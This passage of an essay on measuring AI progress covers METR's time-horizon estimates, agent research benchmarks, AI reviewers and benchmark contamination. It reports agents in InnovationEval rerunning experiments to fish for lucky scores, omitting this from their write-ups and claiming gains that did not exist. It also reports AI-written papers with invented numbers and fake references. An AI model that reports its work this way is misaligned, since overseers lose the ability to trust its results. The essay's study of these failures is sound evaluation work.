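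In the 2025 paper, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at a similar rate. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than the straight-line and hyperbolic trends METR also tried.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

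The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered METR's horizon estimates for older models, by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and raised them for recent ones, by 55% for GPT-5. The models themselves had not changed, so this part of the faster trend came from METR's choice of tasks. METR thinks the new set is better, but accepts that it measures something slightly different.

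Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on November 20, 2026. The update adds some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

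The headline doubling time in METR's 2025 paper was seven months, although some coverage compares the new figure of 3.6 months with a four-month doubling time in METR's "original" chart. Time Horizon 1.1 is a better comparison. The new figure is about 110 days, which falls between that version's estimates for the period since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days). The update is therefore good evidence that the fast growth of the last few years has continued, but much weaker evidence that growth has sped up again.

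### How precise the figures are

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 runs in the public data for METR's original time-horizon estimates and 24,008 in the data for Time Horizon 1.1. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

The number of runs also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined repeated runs by the same AI on the same task. If the runs were independent, with success depending only on the AI and the task's human time, about 60% of these groups of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Additional runs on a task mostly repeat earlier results, so METR can get much more precise estimates only by adding tasks.

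The uncertainty is greatest for the best models, because few of the tasks are hard enough for them. Under the original version, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. With the extra tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate became 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon could plausibly be anywhere from most of a working day to more than a working week.

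When METR moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, it checked whether the switch affected results by running five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These shifts are small compared with the confidence intervals, and METR found only minor differences when it ran three models on the new task set in both harnesses.

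The human times are another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, even if it comes from only one or two people. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

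The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves because a uniform error in the human times doesn't affect it. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles too, and the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same. Even an error of 2.3 times would shift the horizons by only about four months of progress at the current rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The public data can't rule this out.

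The human times also have known biases in opposite directions. METR counts only successful attempts, and in HCAST only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If five people finish a task in four hours and five others give up after eight, the recorded length is four hours, although a typical person would need longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its times overestimate how long an expert would take in their own job, because the people it hires have never seen the project.

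### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, much as exam designers estimate a question's difficulty from which students get it right. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, so that the effect of a doubling could vary.

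For most task lengths, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. But it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that this wasn't just a more flexible curve fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models on four, and predicted the results on the fifth. Both models predicted better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for some of those, the corrected horizon fell outside METR's published confidence interval.

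Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's original horizons, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may thus be a good record of how fast general ability on these tasks has grown, while the minutes and hours on its axis are less reliable. This is a problem mainly for anyone who reads "five hours" literally and plans to hand an AI five hours of work.

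All of this is about software tasks. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people took was a poor predictor of AI success. Even for software, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond about 30 hours, where the human data in Time Horizon 1.1 ends.

### Very long tasks and the cost of timing people

Long tasks were a problem for Time Horizon 1.1 almost as soon as METR released it. By Cotra's count, the set contained 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With so few failures left, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. In January, before adding METR's measurements of Opus 4.6 to the trend, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra's guess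 was over 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded by building longer tasks for the November update. Those tasks also need reliable human times, and METR had measured these for only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. The other 26 times were estimates. An expert's estimate can be quite good, but errors here wouldn't cancel out of the growth rate, because the long tasks mostly affect the horizons of the newest models. If the best horizon appeared to grow from one hour to 16 hours in a year, it would appear to double every three months. But if the estimates for long tasks were twice as long as they should be, the true horizon at the end of the year would be eight hours, and the doubling time would be four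 months.

METR relies on estimates because timing people is expensive. The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, or about three hours each. If a task takes a 40-hour week and half of the attempts fail, METR would need about six attempts to get three successful times. That is 240 hours if the people who fail also work the whole week, or $24,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Thirty such tasks would need 7,200 hours, nearly three times the human work in the entire 2025 paper, and the same number of month-long tasks would need four times that. Skilled people who can leave their jobs for a month are also hard to find.

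Even with unlimited money, the unit may stop making sense for very long tasks. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that people can't easily split up. Debugging one failing test qualifies because each step depends on the result of the previous one. But Cotra points out that a team can usually divide a month-long software project into parts, and that almost any project that takes years consists of smaller ones. If long projects are just collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts.

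Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague suggested measuring instead how long a large team would need. A big project that a hundred people could split up and finish in a week would not count as long, but a problem they couldn't solve any faster than one person would.

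### Clean tasks, messy work and judgement

The most common objection to time horizons is that the tasks are much cleaner than real work. They come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, whereas real jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals nobody has fully specified. METR agrees with most of this. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do without knowing the project.

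Knowing the code can greatly reduce the time a task takes. Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and the code's maintainers on a small set of real changes from METR's own projects, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long. A fix rated as a five-hour task because it takes a contractor that long might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, so a model with a five-hour horizon may save that maintainer very little time.

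Automatic scoring also makes agents look better than they are. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's data are more than 30 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work.

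METR's main reply is that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the task set. This supports the trend, though not very strongly, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues also say that their checks could detect only large differences and that progress on real engineering jobs might be meaningfully slower.

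For the November update, METR added work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

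Two kinds of task provide little evidence about judgement in general, and how bad the first result is depends on how often the same researchers would call a person's design useful. But designing evaluations is a real part of AI R&D, and METR's staff know that work as well as anyone. The same models can finish a week of well-specified software work, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee that a model can decide what is worth building.

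## Whole research projects judged against human work

RSI Bench specifies what an agent should improve, and METR tested judgement in separate exercises such as designing an evaluation. In a real project, a researcher has to find an idea, build it, work out why it failed and decide what to try next. Two groups tested agents on this whole process in 2026 by giving them problems that human researchers had recently worked on.

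### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one in a paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results, which all concern a single paper. That paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model learn from its own mistakes. When a model writes a program that crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a low score and little else. SDPO also shows the same model its failed program and the error message, which helps it predict what it should have written. Training then pushes the model to make those better predictions without the error message.

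Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, compared with at most 12 on RSI Bench. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieves.

Sol got 35%, on a generous reading. It seems to have copied earlier techniques it had access to, and its method made training much slower. This matters because anyone willing to wait longer could train with the old method for longer. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains outside the task, Sol's share dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

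### The best of ten useless runs

Fable 5's claimed improvement came from luck. Two runs of the same training program end with slightly different scores, because chance affects details such as the order of the training examples. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical runs and reported the better results.

Suppose, for example, that the existing method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. An agent makes a change that has no effect, so its runs also average 60. If it does ten runs and keeps the best, that run will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 63. The agent can then truthfully report a run that scored 63 against an average of 60. If the human researchers' real improvement was 9 points, the useless change would seem to have achieved a third of it.

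| Runs of a useless method | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 65.0 |

The remedy is to rerun the winning method and count only the new runs, which would average 60. More reruns make that average more precise. In the image-classifier speedrun described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, testers ran Fable's solution 200 times, which cuts the error from chance to about a fourteenth of a single run's.

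Honest researchers also fool themselves this way, but the transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms drew on. Owen and Bye can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a researcher who delegated the project would have to check every result.

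### Having the idea and making it work

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Their runs therefore mostly tested whether they could make a known idea work, rather than whether they could invent it.

Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention the method. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still did worse than the original SDPO.

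Giving agents the idea didn't close the gap, so poor execution must be holding them back as well as a lack of good ideas. I think Fable 5.1's case is the most informative, because when a method that is known to work fails, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the implementation. An agent that can't tell a bad idea from a bug will also discard good ideas of its own.

However, these runs don't show that agents are worse than people at this step. Rebuilding a method from a paper is hard for people too, as the PhDs' low scores on PaperBench show. Epoch AI compared the agents with the finished work of SDPO's inventors, who presumably had far longer to work on it.

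### Shadow evaluations

InnovationEval still gives the agent a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a question and asked for a paper good enough for a top conference. In their method, called shadow evaluation, the agent works on the central question of a strong paper that isn't public yet, and that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the authors' answer online or in its training data, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

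The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by an automated system called the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But acceptance depends partly on chance. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. AI-written papers also cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one in.

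Kirgis and colleagues used two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. In the Personas project, from the UK AI Security Institute, researchers study whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that they can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The task in the TabPFN project, from the University of Toronto, is to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. The alarm should go off when new data has changed in a way that makes the predictions worse, but not when the change is harmless.

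Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, GPU time, full web access and $3,000 to spend on model usage. Each could also get reviews of its drafts from another copy of the model and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, Personas got a 2 and TabPFN got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that its main measure might be circular. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, found that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper's alternative alarm beat two established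 methods on artificial data, but it did considerably worse on real data, where the agent never compared it with those methods.

The engineering went much better. The agents fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with human help only on matters such as a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before seeing any results, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The authors also thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. Most of the trouble came after those ideas ran into difficulty, and Kirgis and colleagues sort it into five failure modes:

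- Poor judgement about what a good paper needs. The agents dropped ambitious ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- Uncreative responses to problems. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
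- Failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then stuck with its negative conclusion although it had about 110 hours left.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could check it at any time.
- Drifting from instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which at NeurIPS would have meant rejection without review.

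Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness to check whether OpenClaw or Opus had caused the failures. Sol found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly or for writing. Nearly all of the failure modes appeared again.

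Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which had been a problem in InnovationEval, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Sol, which had repeated runs in InnovationEval in the hope of a lucky score, recorded its hypotheses in advance here and reported a negative result. I suspect the agents behaved differently because an agent writing a paper can present a failure as its finding, whereas InnovationEval gave agents a score to beat, which rewards lucky runs.

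### How fair the experts were

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment to the review, Africa said the agent's paper missed the point of the original one, a complaint an ordinary reviewer couldn't have made. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These biases might have lowered the agents' scores by a point, but they don't explain a possibly circular measure or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues released the full reviews so that others can judge.

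The lack of a human comparison is more serious. Nobody gave a researcher the same question, six days and the same budget, and the reviewers didn't score the original papers on the same form. The agents' work clearly fell short of a good conference paper, but many capable researchers would also fall short with only a week.

A larger study from November, "A Society of AI Scientists", compared agents with people more directly. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, raters who didn't know which studies were AI-written scored the agents' work above recent human preprints on rigour but below them on novelty and significance. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. People chose the research topics,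 and preprints are an easier standard than strong NeurIPS submissions. Even so, the result suggests that agents can already do careful work at scale and that finding something worth doing is harder.

### Why an AI reviewer can't be trusted alone

Expert reviewers are expensive, so many groups use AI to grade AI-written papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. In their setup, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, 117 papers in all, at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the finished paper, then scored these papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference.

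The scoring tool gave papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 for a typical human submission. But the tool could barely separate good human papers from bad ones. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while the gap in human reviewers' scores for the same papers was 1.52. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores to make its decisions.

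The tool's written reviews are a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues read them and judged that the tool would have accepted 76% of the papers ICLR accepted and 52% of those it rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a favourable review raises the chance that a paper was accepted only from 32% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review every paper again, this time with access to the code and logs, and checked the problems by hand. The table shows the results.

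| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Paper doesn't match the work done | Fake or faulty references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappears when reviewers can see the work behind the papers. Even careful reading of a paper wouldn't reliably catch an invented number, because it looks the same as a real one. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. More computing power didn't help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it redid its more demanding projects on eight much faster chips.

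These models are old, but the problem persists. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a December study in which 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects.

There is also good evidence in favour of AI reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one that combines five separate reviews and matches conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a coin flip would score 50%. The Stanford tool's balanced accuracy, calculated from its figures, is 62%. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

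I don't think these results conflict with ResearchArena. An AI can write a more useful critique of a human's paper than most experts would and still have no way to check whether an agent ran the experiments described in its own paper. AI reviewers also have biases that matter more when the author is an AI. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites audits in which AI reviewers gave inflated scores to AI-written papers and rewarded confident overclaiming.

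Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same things. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a study of 1,404 conference submissions in which eight models from different developers together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found. When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores.

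The shadow evaluations are slightly more encouraging. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. But it mostly rated the papers weak rejects when the experts thought they were much worse. Because both papers were bad, the evaluations couldn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. For now, a sensible arrangement is to have AI reviewers with access to the code screen out the worst papers and experts judge the rest.

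### Few projects and quickly outdated models

Two projects are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At 30%, the median forecast of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, it would fail twice about half of the time. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence than their number, since the same mistakes appeared in both projects and with both models. InnovationEval's sample is even smaller in one respect, because it uses only one human method, which may be unusually hard to match.

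Larger samples would be expensive. If each attempt took 3,000 GPU-hours, making 1,755 attempts, as on RSI Bench, would take about 5.3 million GPU-hours and cost more than $10 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Each shadow evaluation also takes days of an expert's time and needs a team willing to share unpublished work.

In return, these tests are closer to real research and harder to game. An expert can reject a paper for a fault that nobody thought to put in a scoring rule, and an agent can't look up an answer that hasn't been published. I would give two detailed expert rejections more weight than a small change in a benchmark average when judging whether agents can run a project alone, but much less when judging how fast agents are improving.

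The results also go out of date quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues published in August, they were already planning to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, and by December Anthropic had reached Fable 5.2. In InnovationEval, a paper also stops being a test of invention once new models have trained on it. Epoch AI can switch to a newer paper, but if a model gets 15% on one paper and its successor gets 40% on the next, the only reason may be that the second paper was easier to match. To measure progress, Epoch AI would need to run old and new models on the same unseen paper each time.

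It can even be unclear which version of a model a benchmark tested. Kirgis and colleagues write that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in several independent tests the model refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's failure on InnovationEval may therefore understate what Anthropic's researchers could get from the unrestricted model.

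## How a developer's training priorities show up in its scores

Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 are unusual because companies rarely lower a model's abilities on purpose. Far more often, they train a model heavily on the skills they want most, and its scores on those skills rise faster than its other scores. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on which skills the developer prioritized.

### From a goal to a published score

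OpenAI wanted to have AI with the research skills of an intern by September 2026, and The Information reports that its goal of automating research is one reason the company has focused so heavily on coding.

The company then needs training tasks that resemble the goal, mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at startups that sell such tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but a faithful copy of a product like the office chat program Slack, for agents to practise in, can cost around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. Companies also build tasks themselves, partly because they know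 AI research better than their suppliers, and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

The need for a grader narrows the choice of tasks. Companies began with mathematics and code because software can check the answers, and they are now adding office work such as filing expense reports. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same tests although some reflect better engineering decisions, a difference that a simple pass-or-fail grader can't reward. Benchmark designers need automatic grading too, so training and testing tend to cover and omit the same skills. Startups sell the same kind of task for both purposes, and an employee at one put demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking.

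Developers also choose which results to announce. If two equally good models each win 20 of 40 benchmarks by chance, each developer can publish a table showing only the 20 its model won.

### Three explanations for a rising score

Suppose a new model scores 70% on a software repair benchmark where its predecessor scored 50%. The new model may be more capable in general, or it may be better at repairing software in particular because the developer trained it on thousands of repairs. Or the developer may have fitted it to this one test, for instance by training on data that contained the answers. New tasks can help distinguish these explanations.

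| Explanation | Fresh repair tasks | Unrelated tasks, such as reading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Broad improvement | Similar rise | Clear rise |
| Improvement in a targeted skill | Similar rise | Little change |
| Fitting to one test | Little change | Little change |

Most real gains are probably a mixture of broad improvement, improvement in the targeted skill, and fitting to the benchmark. If the new model's score rises 20 points, and it does 14 points better on fresh repairs and 5 points better on unrelated tasks, then roughly 5 points come from broad improvement, 9 from the targeted skill and 6 from fitting. These numbers are only a guide, because they assume that a point means the same thing on every test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes language models' benchmark scores to a similar mixture of memorised questions, generalisation from similar training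 examples, and reliance on surface patterns such as a question's wording.

Fresh tasks are a fairly reliable check for contamination, which means that test material got into the training data. Performance on one test usually predicts performance on similar tests, so a lower score than expected on a new one can be a sign of contamination, as *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) notes. Unrelated tasks are harder to find, because outsiders don't know what the company trained on. Chart reading, for example, may have been another of its targets.

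### Test answers in the training data

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects, and model announcements came to include scores on it as standard. OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), cites two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

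Faulty tasks make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes that the description left out. The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

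Contamination makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's ID.

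This is strong evidence that three competing companies had trained their models on some of the answers. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Doing so would require new repair tasks of the same difficulty. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases using the same questioning.

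Developers can screen their training data for test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch a copied task but would probably miss a thousand new tasks written in the style of a benchmark. There is a good argument that it should miss them, since they teach a real skill, but they would still raise the score on that benchmark more than the model's general ability.

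### What each developer's models are good at

If companies train for different things, their models should have different strengths even when they are equally good overall. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, looked for such differences with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. With one coding test and one maths test, the first sum might be the total of the two scores and the second might be the coding score minus the maths score. A model with 70% on coding and 50% on maths would then have the same total as a model with 50% on coding and 70% on maths, but the second sum would be 20 points for one and -20 for the other.

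Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on scores from benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second component gave high weights to benchmarks that test operating a computer and doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights to those that test video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, which came to be called "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

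The statistical evidence for Claudiness is thin. The component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with what random data would produce, and Epoch AI filled in many models' missing scores from similar models. But the pattern matches what people generally understood Anthropic's priorities to be, and a newer analysis with a different method found a similar one.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have done better on software, and worse on maths, than their general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predict. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to calculate the same index from software or maths benchmarks alone, by keeping the estimate of each benchmark's difficulty and recalculating only the model's ability.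 A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Claude's maths gap may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores. These scores compare a model with other language models, so a low maths ECI could mean that Anthropic neglected maths or that its competitors trained for it especially hard.

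Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, compared many more developers. They used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For each period from March 2024 to September 2026, they took every developer's best model and adjusted its ratings in eight categories for the model's overall strength and for how high ratings generally are in each category. The adjusted ratings showed where a developer did better or worse than its overall strength would suggest.

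Most of these differences did not persist, but in 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the difference had the same direction in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in English. If the direction were decided by a coin toss each quarter, we would expect fewer than one of the 104 to be that consistent. A developer's models in neighbouring quarters are often the same or closely related, which makes consistency more likely than coin tosses would suggest, but 29 is still a lot.

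Developers also tended to catch up where they were behind. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next release. An unluckily low rating usually rises the next time, but Raman and colleagues found that this couldn't explain the whole effect. They don't claim that the leaderboard caused the catching up, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies look at their weak scores and buy training data to improve them.

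All these differences are small compared with what benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models identically.) The figures partly reflect when the models were released, since, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks.

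Epoch AI's Claudiness analysis gives two explanations that would produce almost the same correlations between benchmark scores. A single underlying ability could be improving and raising every score, or the abilities could be separate, with companies paying to improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The correlations alone are therefore weak evidence that most progress is broad improvement. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

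Some of the training companies pay for clearly carries over to other tasks, though how far is still unknown. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that models have got better at puzzles from an undisclosed game that companies probably never trained on. Models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a test in which they rebuild large software packages.

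### Choosing which scores to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

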